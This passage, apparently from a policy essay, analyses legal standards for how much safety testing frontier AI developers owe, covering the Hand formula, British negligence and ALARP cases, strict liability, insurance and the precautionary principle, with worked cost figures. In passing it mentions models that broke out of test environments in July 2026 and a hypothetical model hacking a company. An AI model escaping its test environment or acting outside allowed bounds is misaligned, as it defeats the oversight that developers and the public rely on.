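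The results depend just as heavily on the size of the loss. If the worst event would kill 50 people, and each death is valued at $10 million, the loss is $500 million. Standard testing would then be worth its extra cost only if *p* exceeded 3%, and deep testing only if *p* exceeded 79%.

### Small chances and grave harms

A developer might object that no court would blame it for ignoring a 1 in 100,000 chance. *Bolton v Stone* (1951) gives this objection some support. A cricket ball hit Miss Stone as she stood outside her house, almost 100 yards from the batsman. The top of the ground's fence was about 17 feet above the pitch, and there was evidence of only about six balls reaching the road in 38 years. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the cricket club had not been negligent.

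Lord Porter, one of the judges, reasoned that nobody could drive a car or fly an aeroplane if every foreseeable accident counted as negligence. In his view, an injury must be probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it. Taken alone, this reasoning would excuse developers from most testing for tail risk, since a reasonable person doesn't expect a 1 in 100,000 event to happen, however many people it would kill.

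Lord Reid agreed with the result but considered how serious a possible injury would be as well as how likely it was. This is much closer to Hand's approach and better suited to extreme harms. But he thought the difficulty of taking precautions should not count, so a club that cannot play cricket on its ground without creating a substantial risk should not play there. Under the Hand formula, even a substantial risk is acceptable if reducing it costs enough.

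The House of Lords had already given weight to the seriousness of a possible injury in *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950). Paris worked in the council's garage and, as the council knew, was practically blind in one eye. While he was hammering out a bolt, a metal splinter hit his good eye and left him completely blind. The council argued that it didn't give goggles to workers with two good eyes either, and that doing so was not standard practice, but it lost. According to the case summary *Paris v Stepney*, the council should have given him goggles because an eye injury would be more serious for him than for his colleagues.

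Paris was no more likely than his colleagues to be hit by a splinter, so the decision depended on the size of the harm. By the same reasoning, two AI models that are equally likely to contribute to an attack may need very different amounts of testing if one could help poison a household and the other could help start an epidemic.

The most useful older case for tail risk is *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty*, known as *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* and reported in 1967. It reached the Privy Council, a London court that then heard final appeals from Australia. Someone on the ship *Wagon Mound* failed to close a valve, and furnace oil spilled into Sydney Harbour. Sparks from welding ignited the oil, and the fire damaged two other ships. According to H2O's *Wagon Mound No. 2*, a casebook summary, the trial judge rejected the negligence claim because he found that the ship's officers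 would have thought such a fire possible only in very exceptional circumstances.

The Privy Council disagreed. Lord Reid, writing for the court, explained that a reasonable person ignores a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The officers had no such reason. Spilling the oil was an offence and wasted money, and according to *The Wagon Mound No.2*, stopping the spill would have cost nothing.

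Lord Reid now took into account the difficulty of precautions, which he had set aside in *Bolton v Stone*. The two opinions are consistent if cost can excuse taking a small risk but not a substantial one. It is unclear whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths would count as small or substantial. If a court called it substantial because of the death toll, the developer could not use the cost of deep testing as a defence.

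*The Wagon Mound (No 2)* counts against a developer that does no testing. Light testing costs $200,000, which is trivial next to the cost of a frontier model, and by the formula it is worth doing even if *p* is 1 in a million. The case gives less support for deep testing, because $100 million is the kind of considerable expense that Lord Reid accepted as a reason for neglecting a small risk. A court would then have to weigh that expense against the risk and the severity of the harm.

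British judges still reason along these lines. *Liability for Accident in Public Park* (Goudie, 2020) describes a ruling that a London council had no duty to warn people on a path that a cricket match with a hard ball was being played beside it. A foreseeable accident is not enough to establish a duty, because the court must also consider how serious and how likely the accident is, and what could be done about it.

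### When the whole industry does too little

The council in the goggles case pointed to what other employers did. A developer might similarly say that it tested as thoroughly as its competitors. Learned Hand dealt with this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*.

Two tugs were towing barges of coal up the American east coast in March 1928 when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs had taken shelter, but these two had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed the warnings. A reliable receiver was cheap and could save a ship, but most tug companies did not supply them at the time. Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a new device and that courts must decide what care requires.

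A developer therefore can't rely on having tested as much as its rivals. If they all run standard testing and *p* is 1 in 10,000, they may all be negligent. This is an important protection when only a few companies set the industry's habits and each saves money if the others test less.

But the tug owners could have bought proven radios for a small sum, while a frontier developer would have to spend $100 million on a programme that misses a fifth of dangerous models. Judges may therefore hesitate to condemn an industry for not running eight-week laboratory trials, especially if experts disagree about their value. Common practice also remains useful evidence. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand left open whether custom should decide if barges need an attendant at night. If one developer regularly gives outside evaluators 20 business days with its models, its competitors will struggle to convince a jury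 that this is impracticable.

### Proving that more testing would have helped

The Hand formula determines only whether the developer was careless. To win damages, a claimant normally also has to prove that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. This can be hard to prove when the developer skipped an imperfect test, because the test might have missed the problem anyway.

Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000 and the developer runs standard testing, finds nothing and releases the model, and the disaster happens. Under the formula, the developer should have run deep testing. Standard testing misses 50 out of every 100 dangerous models. Deep testing would catch 30 of those 50, assuming it also catches everything that standard testing does, and safeguards would then have prevented the disaster in 80% of those 30 cases, or 24. So the chance that deep testing would have prevented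 this disaster is 24 in 50, or 48%. The claimant loses because this is two percentage points short of 50%, even though the omitted precaution was worth several times its cost on average.

The exact result depends on the invented figures, but the problem is general. Each improvement in testing may be well worth its cost even if it is unlikely to prevent any particular disaster. Some American courts have relaxed the requirement in medical cases by compensating patients for losing a chance of recovery. If courts don't do something similar for AI, the threat of a lawsuit will give developers less reason to test than the formula implies.

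### Why negligence might suit AI

Negligence has had few defenders among scholars of AI liability, most of whom prefer stricter rules. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the case for it as the main basis of liability for the companies that develop general-purpose models. (Tort law is the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence.)

One reason is that negligence covers more than product liability does. It applies to any activity that poses a foreseeable risk of physical injury, while product liability applies only when someone supplies a product commercially. A model can do damage without a sale, for example when its developer uses it internally, when thieves steal it, or when the developer gives it away. This broader scope is especially useful for testing, since the models that broke out of test environments in July 2026 caused trouble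 during the tests.

Negligence is also flexible, in that the duty to take reasonable care can change with the model and the available tests. Rules designed for cars or medical devices fit frontier models badly, because the same model can write advice, run software and carry out long plans of its own. But a flexible duty also means that a developer doesn't know in advance how much testing a jury will consider reasonable.

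Ramakrishnan also suggests that for enormous risks, such as a biological catastrophe, the total harm prevented and benefits provided may matter more than fairness between the two parties in court. This is a strong argument for the cost-benefit reading, because a dispute between one family and one company is a poor setting for deciding how to protect a million people. But the argument will not persuade someone who believes that people have a right not to be put in danger for a company's profit. Ramakrishnan does not dismiss that view, and the article puts ideas of justice between the parties at the core of tort law.

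The article proposes two changes to make negligence work better for AI:

- **A wider duty of care.** Negligence law rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm. Courts should make an exception when a model does something, such as defrauding a customer, that would be a serious wrong if a human did it.
- **A malfunction rule.** When a model has clearly malfunctioned, a jury should be able to find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

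The second change would probably encourage testing, because records of a thorough evaluation would be a developer's best defence if it had to explain a malfunction to a jury.

### The incentive not to look

The same records can also help the claimant. A company that tests a model and finds a danger creates evidence that it knew about the danger, and the claimant's lawyers can usually demand internal documents. If the company had never run the test, the lawyers would have to show what it would have revealed. Ramakrishnan therefore expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This is a serious drawback because governments and the public depend on developers to discover most of what is known about the risks.

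Under negligence law, a developer can't escape liability by deliberately remaining ignorant of a risk, because Lord Reid's rule in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* covers risks that a person "knows or ought to know" about. The rule works well against a company that skipped a routine benchmark, but less well at the frontier, where the relevant safety test may not exist yet and a court can't easily say what the developer would have found.

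It is hard to tell how strong the effect is. Frontier developers publish long reports with plenty of unflattering results, such as Anthropic's admission that its model had outgrown many of the company's most concrete tests. Ramakrishnan even allows that exposure to lawsuits may be part of why the industry takes some risks seriously. But published reports can't show which tests a company skipped on its lawyers' advice.

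Ramakrishnan concludes that changes to liability rules cannot fix this problem, and that government bodies or neutral outside experts should have the power to make developers investigate risks before harm occurs. Liability would remain as a backstop in case regulators are incompetent or too close to the industry. This division of work is sensible because a regulator that can order tests stops companies from gaining an advantage by staying ignorant of risks.

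### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American law already applies strict liability to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, defends this approach for advanced AI in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, supported strict liability in a model bill in 2026.

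The case for strict liability begins with the risk that remains after reasonable care. Nobody yet knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe, so a developer can do everything a court would ask and still put people in great danger. Negligence law leaves victims to bear that risk, whereas strict liability shifts it to the developer, who must then consider whether releasing the model is worthwhile at all. Under strict liability, a victim also doesn't have to identify the test the developer should have run, which only a few specialists could do.

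Strict liability doesn't necessarily lead to more testing. Suppose *p* is 1 in 100,000, and the developer wants to minimise the sum of its testing costs and the damages it expects to pay. That sum is $100 million with no testing, $92.2 million with light testing, $65 million with standard testing and $136 million with deep testing. The developer therefore chooses standard testing, which is also the level the Hand formula gives. But under strict liability the developer, rather than the victims, bears the remaining $60 million of expected harm, so a developer that expects to earn less than $65 million from the model won't release it.

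Ramakrishnan's main reply is that models bring large benefits to people other than the developer and its customers, so a developer that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may be too cautious. Suppose the model would earn its developer $50 million and bring others $200 million in benefits, for instance by helping them defend against cyberattacks. If testing costs and expected damages came to $65 million, strict liability would stop a release that leaves society $185 million better off. A court in a negligence case can count the benefits to others when it decides what care was reasonable.

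This objection is right about the incentive, but bakers and bridge builders don't capture all the benefits of their work either, and they still pay for much of the harm they cause. If society wants a model that its developer can't afford to insure, taxpayers could subsidise it, which would spread the cost more fairly than leaving it with whoever happens to be hurt. A jury also probably couldn't estimate such diffuse benefits after a disaster.

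A compromise would tie the liability rule to testing. As Ramakrishnan notes, Matthew Scherer proposed in 2016 that strict liability should ordinarily apply to AI systems that a specialised agency has not certified as safe. Developers would then have a reason to submit to the agency's tests. But a certificate based on weak tests would give a dangerous model legal protection.

### Losses too large to pay

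Both kinds of liability discourage developers from causing harm by making them pay for it. But a company can't pay more than it has, and no company could cover a $10 trillion loss. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the developer, one ten times worse would cost its shareholders nothing more.

Suppose the developer has $100 billion in assets, or 1% of the loss. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay only 1% of the expected harm, so the probability must be a hundred times as high for each step of testing to be profitable. Light testing becomes profitable when *p* exceeds 1 in 40,000, standard testing when it exceeds 1.5 in 10,000, and deep testing when it exceeds about 4 in 1,000, which is above the highest informed estimate.

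| *p* | What the Hand formula requires | What pays for a developer with $100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Light | Nothing |
| 1 in 100,000 | Standard | Nothing |
| 1 in 10,000 | Deep | Light |
| 1 in 1,000 | Deep | Standard |

Real companies also care about their reputations, their staff and the people they might hurt, so few would test as little as this. But the table shows that the threat of damages adds little incentive to test where the harm is greatest. It also shows that a poorer company has less reason to test, although a start-up's model can be as dangerous as a large company's.

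Negligence can give a developer a stronger incentive to test than strict liability does, because a developer that meets the required standard owes nothing. A developer with $200 billion in assets and a *p* of 1 in 1,000 faces expected damages of $120 million after standard testing. Under strict liability, spending another $95 million on deep testing would reduce those damages to $72 million, a saving of only $48 million. Under negligence, if courts require deep testing, the same spending would eliminate the entire $120 million. This advantage disappears if courts set the standard too low or if claimants can't prove that deep testing would have helped.

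Mandatory insurance is often proposed to deal with this problem. An insurer that might have to pay a large claim has good reason to inspect the developer's tests and to charge less if they are thorough. The developer then pays for its risk every year through the premium, even if a disaster would cost far more than it could pay. Insurers could also employ specialists to compare several developers, which no individual victim could do.

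American nuclear power has a system of this kind. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor operators must buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents among themselves, up to about $16 billion in total. Sharing losses gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants.

In the worked case, however, $16 billion is less than 0.2% of the loss. If that were the most the developer and its insurer could lose, moving from light to standard testing would save less in expected claims than it cost, unless *p* was close to 1 in 1,000. Lawmakers could require more cover, but the entire insurance industry could not pay $10 trillion. Insurers also normally set prices from past claims, and there are none for AI disasters, so they would have to rely on the same uncertain tests and expert estimates as everyone else.

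Mandatory insurance is therefore a good remedy for accidents that cost millions or a few billion dollars, and the inspections that come with it may reveal larger dangers. But insurance can't make a developer face the full cost of an epidemic. A government could charge a fee for the risk above the insured amount, but it would have to estimate *p* to set the fee.

Weil suggests using smaller accidents to make up the difference. When a model causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took, so the developer would pay while it still had money. This is a clever solution for dangers that give some warning, such as a model that breaks out of its test environment and hacks one company. It does nothing for a danger whose first sign is the disaster itself. It would also strengthen the incentive for secrecy, because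 a company that reported a near miss could have to pay far more than the damage it caused.

### Reasonable care in legislation

A developer's ability to pay damages matters less if the state can enforce a duty before anyone is hurt. California tried to create such a duty in 2024 with a bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and test their models before release. The attorney general could have sued over a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

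An earlier draft required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause such harm. The change to "reasonable care" brought the bill closer to ordinary negligence, under which a developer can be careful and still leave some risk. The bill still did not specify how much testing was reasonable, which is the main weakness of negligence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. In 2025 California passed a narrower law, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. As Ramakrishnan points out, the legislature wrote in the law's findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the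 foreseeable risks". The phrase is close to Hand's reasoning, but the law leaves each developer to work out what it means for a testing budget.

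## The gross disproportion reading: British safety law

The Hand formula gives a dollar of the developer's money the same weight as a dollar of harm to strangers. Under the gross disproportion test, British safety law gives the harm more weight, so a company must take a precaution even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents.

One reason for giving safety extra weight is that a developer knows what a month of expert testing costs but can only estimate the harm it would prevent, and the estimate is often made by people who want to release the model. If cost and harm counted equally, slight optimism in that estimate could change the decision. The people at risk also have no say in the decision and receive little of the profit, so it is fairer to risk wasting some of the company's money than to risk their lives.

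### Edwards v National Coal Board

The standard comes from a case about a mining accident. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure, unless this was not "reasonably practicable". A miner named Edwards died when the side of such a road collapsed.

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner has a defence if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, meaning that the risk is insignificant in comparison. The court added that cost counts for less as the risk grows. Pipeline operators still quote this passage in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020).

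The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applies the same phrase to employers generally. They must protect their workers, and other people their business may affect, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually speak of reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees British nuclear sites, treats the two phrases as similar in meaning in its guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*.

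An employer can break this duty without hurting anyone. In 1993, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees because the museum's cooling system contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. Prosecutors didn't have to show that any passer-by had inhaled the bacteria. This makes the duty better suited to tail risk than a damages claim, which can't be brought until the disaster has happened.

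### Who has to prove it

In *Edwards*, the mine owner bore the burden of proof. In criminal trials, section 40 of the 1974 Act also places the burden on the accused, who must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant must prove that the defendant should have done more.

ONR asks only what more a company could do to reduce the risk and why it shouldn't do it. A company can't justify leaving out a measure by saying it can't afford it, because ONR holds companies of every size to the same standard. A start-up with a dangerous model would therefore have to do as much testing as a large company with the same model.

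The European Commission challenged the British limit on employers' safety duty in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05). It argued that a 1989 EU directive required employers to ensure workers' safety and allowed exceptions only for unforeseeable or exceptional events. The Court of Justice dismissed the claim in 2007. It held that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not proved that the British limit broke EU law. The court did not endorse the limit, and the case concerned workplaces rather than AI, but it shows that a safety duty limited by cost can survive a challenge under EU law.

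### Bands of tolerable risk

A company could do everything reasonably practicable and still leave people in great danger. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, therefore also asks whether a risk is tolerable at all. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three bands.

A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is generally unacceptable whatever the benefits of the activity. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and regulators usually ask for nothing more, although the legal duty to reduce risk still applies. Risks between these limits are tolerable if the company has reduced them as low as reasonably practicable. HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits rarely decide a case, because most industries keep risks well below them.

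These limits concern the risk to one person, which is a poor guide to the risk of a disaster that could kill many people at once. HSE separately treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a large industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

The two kinds of limit lead to opposite conclusions in the worked case. A million deaths would be about one in 8,000 of the world's population. Even if *p* is 1 in 1,000, an average person's risk of dying is about 1 in 8 million, which is broadly acceptable. The criterion for large accidents is set at 50 deaths, so we have to extend it to a million. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, assumes that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the death toll. A million deaths is 20,000 times as many as 50, so the limit would be 1 in 100 million a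 year.

If the danger falls within a single year, even the lowest informed estimate of *p*, 1 in a million, is 100 times that limit. Deep testing and safeguards would reduce the risk by 64%, to 36 times the limit. No testing programme in the worked case could then justify the release.

This stretches the criterion a long way from its basis, the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. HSE warns that it may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crowd crush. But the limits on individual risk are a worse guide, because they would class a disaster that kills a million people as trivial as long as the danger is spread across the whole world. HSE recognises that society may reject some risks, however unlikely, because the consequences are too extreme.

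### How much is "gross"

An analyst can test whether a safety measure's cost is grossly disproportionate by dividing it by the value of the harm prevented and comparing the ratio with a "disproportion factor". According to UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), which summarises HSE's view, a company may reject a measure if the ratio exceeds the factor. With a factor of 1, this test would be the same as the Hand formula.

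No statute or judgment sets the factor, and HSE has no formula for it. The usual figures come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, where HSE's former director general, John Locke, suggested up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for higher ones. ONR still cites them. HSE's guidance on chemical sites also mentioned 10 as an upper value and suggested the factor should rise as the risk approaches the intolerable band.

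Before weighing costs against benefits, companies are expected to follow "relevant good practice", meaning controls that normally reduce a similar risk far enough. ONR warns companies not to use cost-benefit analysis to reject such practice unless their alternative is at least as good. Good practice need not be the best available, so British law is less demanding in this respect than the EU code of practice, which often calls for state-of-the-art methods. For new kinds of risk, good practice is only a starting point, and companies have to justify their choices in more detail.

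### A factor of 10 in the worked case

The next table compares the extra cost of each step with the extra harm it prevents, and gives the programme required under three factors.

| *p* | Cost ÷ benefit, light to standard | Cost ÷ benefit, standard to deep | Factor of 1 (Hand) | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 40 | Light | Standard | Standard |
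| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 4 | Standard | Standard | Deep |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.4 | Deep | Deep | Deep |

When *p* is 1 in a million, the developer must run standard testing even though the step up to it costs 1.5 times its benefit. Moving to deep testing would cost about 40 times its benefit, which is still excessive. At 1 in 100,000, that move costs about four times its benefit, so the developer must make it if the disproportion factor is 10 but not if it is 2. With a factor of 10, deep testing becomes compulsory once *p* exceeds about 1 in 250,000, compared with 1 in 25,000 under the Hand formula.

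A factor of 10, the top of the customary range, fits better here than a factor of 2. The factor is supposed to rise with the danger, and the danger here lies in how many people could die at once. A developer could still argue for 2 because each person's risk is so low.

At 1 in 100,000, the extra caution means spending $95 million on the step to deep testing to prevent 2.4 expected deaths, or about $40 million per life. Road safety or vaccines could probably save lives for less, but a regulator that excuses the developer from testing doesn't get the $95 million to spend on them. The objection that resources could do more good elsewhere is stronger for scarce experts, because the developer could move them to other safety work.

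### A standard under revision

HSE's general bands still stand, but the gross disproportion test has drawn criticism. In *Baker v Quantum*, a 2011 case about noise in clothing factories, a Supreme Court judge called the test an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce took up the criticism in November 2025. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) reports that the taskforce recommended asking what is proportionate in view of many aspects of the risk. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed substantially the same wording.

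The UK government accepted the Taskforce's recommendations in March 2026. It promised to define the test in legislation for the nuclear industry by the end of the year. It also promised that an expert panel would clarify by June how that industry should apply HSE's bands, though the panel's remit did not include changing them. By late September, the clarification of the risk definitions was more than 90 days late, according to *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). ONR was also revising the principles its inspectors use to assess nuclear safety and expected to publish the final version in December, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (nuclear-news, 2026).

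The government's main complaint is that excessive caution makes nuclear power slow and expensive without making it safer. Its example is a target of limiting the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites to 0.02 millisieverts a year, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. If upgrades to meet that target bring no health benefit, they are wasteful. But tiny routine doses are almost the opposite of a tail risk, so the example is a poor reason to relax precautions against a catastrophe. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), a commentary by barristers, makes the related point that caution is a founding principle of nuclear regulation because failure could be catastrophic.

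The Taskforce's wording would also remove the most useful part of the test. An operator now knows that a measure is still compulsory if it costs slightly more than its benefit. Under a duty to do what is "proportionate" in view of many factors, the operator would have to work out what counts as proportionate, as AI developers do.

### From nuclear plants to AI models

Article 9 of the AI Act resembles the British approach. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. Providers must reduce the risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those they can't eliminate, and make sure the remaining risk is acceptable. A lawyer could read this as a duty to keep reducing risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate. But that reading adds a limit, because "technically feasible" is closer to "physically possible", and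 "reasonably practicable" is narrower than that, according to CASCAIDr's summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017).

The gross disproportion reading doesn't automatically apply to frontier models, because Article 9 governs AI systems with particular high-risk uses. The duty to evaluate general-purpose models comes from Article 55, which has no equivalent rule about remaining risk. A regulator that wanted to apply gross disproportion to a frontier model would need another legal basis.

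Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already adopted another part of the British system, the safety case, in their safety frameworks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Safety cases began in British nuclear regulation in 1965, and nuclear operators are still expected to use them to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

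*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that the AI versions leave out much of what makes the method work. The argument in these versions tends to be made once a model is finished, and to rest on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. Aerospace engineers also test their engines, for instance against bird strikes, but the case for an engine's safety rests on decisions made throughout its design.

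This criticism matters for the size of a testing budget, because British law covers any further safety measure a company could take, not only testing. Changing the training so that a model learns less about weapons might remove more risk than deep testing, and for less than $95 million. A developer that had done so might have a good reason to test less. A developer with an excellent testing programme could still be in breach if it had ignored a cheap change to the model. A safety case that reports only test results can't show whether the developer made or ignored such changes.

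### When nobody knows the probability

A multiplier seems a weak answer to deep uncertainty. Informed estimates of *p* in the worked case differ by a factor of 1,000, and a multiplier of 10 has the same effect as raising each estimate tenfold. The range still includes values that make deep testing compulsory and values that do not. If the possible loss had no upper limit, multiplying it by 10 would change nothing.

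The burden of proof matters more than the factor of 10. With that factor, the developer can refuse deep testing only if it shows that *p* is below about 1 in 250,000. If expert estimates are scattered across the whole range, it can't show this and must run the tests. In a negligence case, the claimant would have to show that *p* was above 1 in 25,000 and would fail for the same lack of evidence. Because uncertainty counts against the developer under the gross disproportion rule, that rule also gives it a reason to find out more about the danger.

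The Health and Safety Executive's framework requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, particularly when the harm could be irreversible. It also allows regulators to give more weight to how severe the harm could be than to how likely it is.

The developer could still refuse some tests. Suppose a further programme would cost $1 billion and add one percentage point of sensitivity. Even if *p* is as high as 1 in 1,000, that point prevents $80 million of expected harm, so the programme costs 12.5 times its benefit. The developer can prove gross disproportion without knowing *p* exactly, as long as everyone accepts that it is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

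But the result then depends on whose estimates count as informed. If a court took seriously one expert who put *p* at 1 in 100, the programme would cost only 1.25 times its benefit and become compulsory. Courts require proof only on the balance of probabilities, so one expert's high estimate shouldn't decide the matter when most of the evidence contradicts it. HSE also warns that decisions based on worst cases can overstate risks and impose disproportionate costs. When nobody has observed the danger, however, it may be hard to tell the worst-case estimate from the realistic one.

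## The precautionary reading

The Hand formula and the gross disproportion test both need at least a rough upper limit on *p*, and experts may disagree even about that. On the precautionary reading, a developer or regulator doesn't have to settle the number first. If a harm would be serious and irreversible and little is known about it, lack of proof is not a reason to skip testing.

If a regulator could order thorough tests only after somebody had shown that a model was dangerous, it could hardly ever order them, because the tests are how people find out. Society can tolerate learning from accidents with ordinary products, but when the first accident could kill a million people, waiting for evidence may mean letting that accident happen.

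### The argument step by step

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms that a frontier model could contribute to, such as an epidemic, would be irreversible.
2. Nobody knows how likely these harms are, and nobody can show that they are too unlikely to matter.
3. Testing before release can reveal some of the danger while the developer can still do something about it.
4. A developer that runs an unnecessary test loses money and time, which it can make up later. If it skips a necessary test, the victims can't get their lives back.
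5. People who can't tell which of two mistakes they are about to make should risk the one they can recover from.
6. So a developer can't skip testing just because nobody has proved that its model is dangerous.

The first premise is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can copy them, so the developer can't take the model back. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off, although this doesn't help once an attacker has the instructions. Mougan and colleagues suggest that when nobody has estimated a model's risk, a regulator could choose an evaluation based partly on how the developer will release the model, including whether it will be open source.

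The third premise limits the argument to tests that could change a decision. The fourth is the easiest to attack, since delaying a useful model can also lead to deaths. Even if every premise is true, the conclusion only rules out one excuse for not testing. It doesn't determine whether the developer in the worked case should spend $5 million or $100 million.

### Weak, strong and catastrophic-harm precaution

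The best-known statement of weak precaution is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars governments only from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Few people would reject this, since they insure their homes without proof that a fire is coming. But a developer can easily comply with it and still refuse deep testing, by arguing that $100 million is too much to spend rather than that the danger is unproven.

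Strong precaution requires the developer to show that its model is safe before releasing it. A group of scientists and campaigners who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 declared that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. This is fair in one respect, because the company knows its product best and earns the profit. The EU applies a similar rule to medicines, pesticides and food additives, which companies can't sell until they have done the scientific work and received approval. The AI Act has no approval step for general-purpose models.

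The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a middle course in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). His principle for catastrophic harm is that regulators should take special care over the worst cases even if they can't reliably estimate their probability. He argues that people tend to neglect dangers they have never experienced, and that a catastrophe causes further damage beyond the first deaths. He adds that a society may sensibly pay extra to avoid ruin, as a family does when it buys insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

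Under Sunstein's principle, regulators should still look for the cheapest effective precaution, consider the new risks it creates, and ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. These requirements make the principle much more useful than weak precaution for setting a testing budget, but someone has to decide how much extra weight the worst cases deserve.

### The Commission's conditions

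The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out EU law's version of precaution. The treaty mentioned the principle only in connection with the environment, but the Commission considered it a general principle that also protects human, animal and plant health. The Commission wanted to explain when authorities may use the principle and to prevent them from using it as disguised protectionism.

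An authority must first identify a possible harmful effect and have scientists evaluate it as completely as they can. The principle applies if the evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but the data are too incomplete, inconclusive or imprecise to determine the risk. Scientists don't have to agree, and the authority should take account of a minority view if its holders are credible and reputable. This matters in AI because specialists differ widely about catastrophic risk.

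The authority then decides whether to act, and the Commission calls this a political decision because it depends on how much risk society will accept. Doing nothing can be a legitimate answer. If the authority does act, its measures must meet several conditions:

- **Proportionate:** they must fit the chosen level of protection and must not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response.
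- **Non-discriminatory and consistent:** the authority must treat comparable cases alike, and its measures should resemble those it has taken in similar areas where the science is complete.
- **Cost-examined:** the authority must compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting. The comparison should include an economic analysis where this is feasible, but the protection of health takes precedence over economic considerations.
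- **Provisional:** the authority may keep the measures while the data remain inadequate and the risk is too high to impose on society. It must review them as the science develops.

The authority may also require the producer to supply the missing evidence. It has to justify this case by case, except in areas such as medicines, where approval is already compulsory.

An order to test a model fits these conditions fairly well. Precautionary measures usually restrict something first and leave the research for later, but a testing order requires the research itself. The results reduce the uncertainty that justified the order, and their arrival is a natural time to review it. The non-discrimination rule also matters, because most frontier developers are American. If the Commission ordered deep testing for an American model and accepted light testing for a comparable European one, it would need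 an objective reason.

### Acting before there is proof

The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), which the Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, decided in September 2002. Farmers had long added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make the animals grow faster. In 1998 the Council banned four of these antibiotics. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, so that doctors could no longer rely on related drugs. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin.

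Pfizer had a good argument. Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had found that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. Danish doctors weren't yet using the related drugs on people. The committee wanted figures on how much resistance passed from livestock before it made a full risk assessment. When Denmark sent a new study on live rats, the committee replied that it added nothing new.

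The court upheld the ban anyway. It held that the institutions could act without conclusive evidence that the risk was real or serious, and without waiting for more research or for the harm to occur. It also considered how bad a mistake would be, noting that resistance is a "virtually irreversible phenomenon" with long-term effects on public health. The Council could therefore protect drugs that doctors rarely used at the time but might need later.

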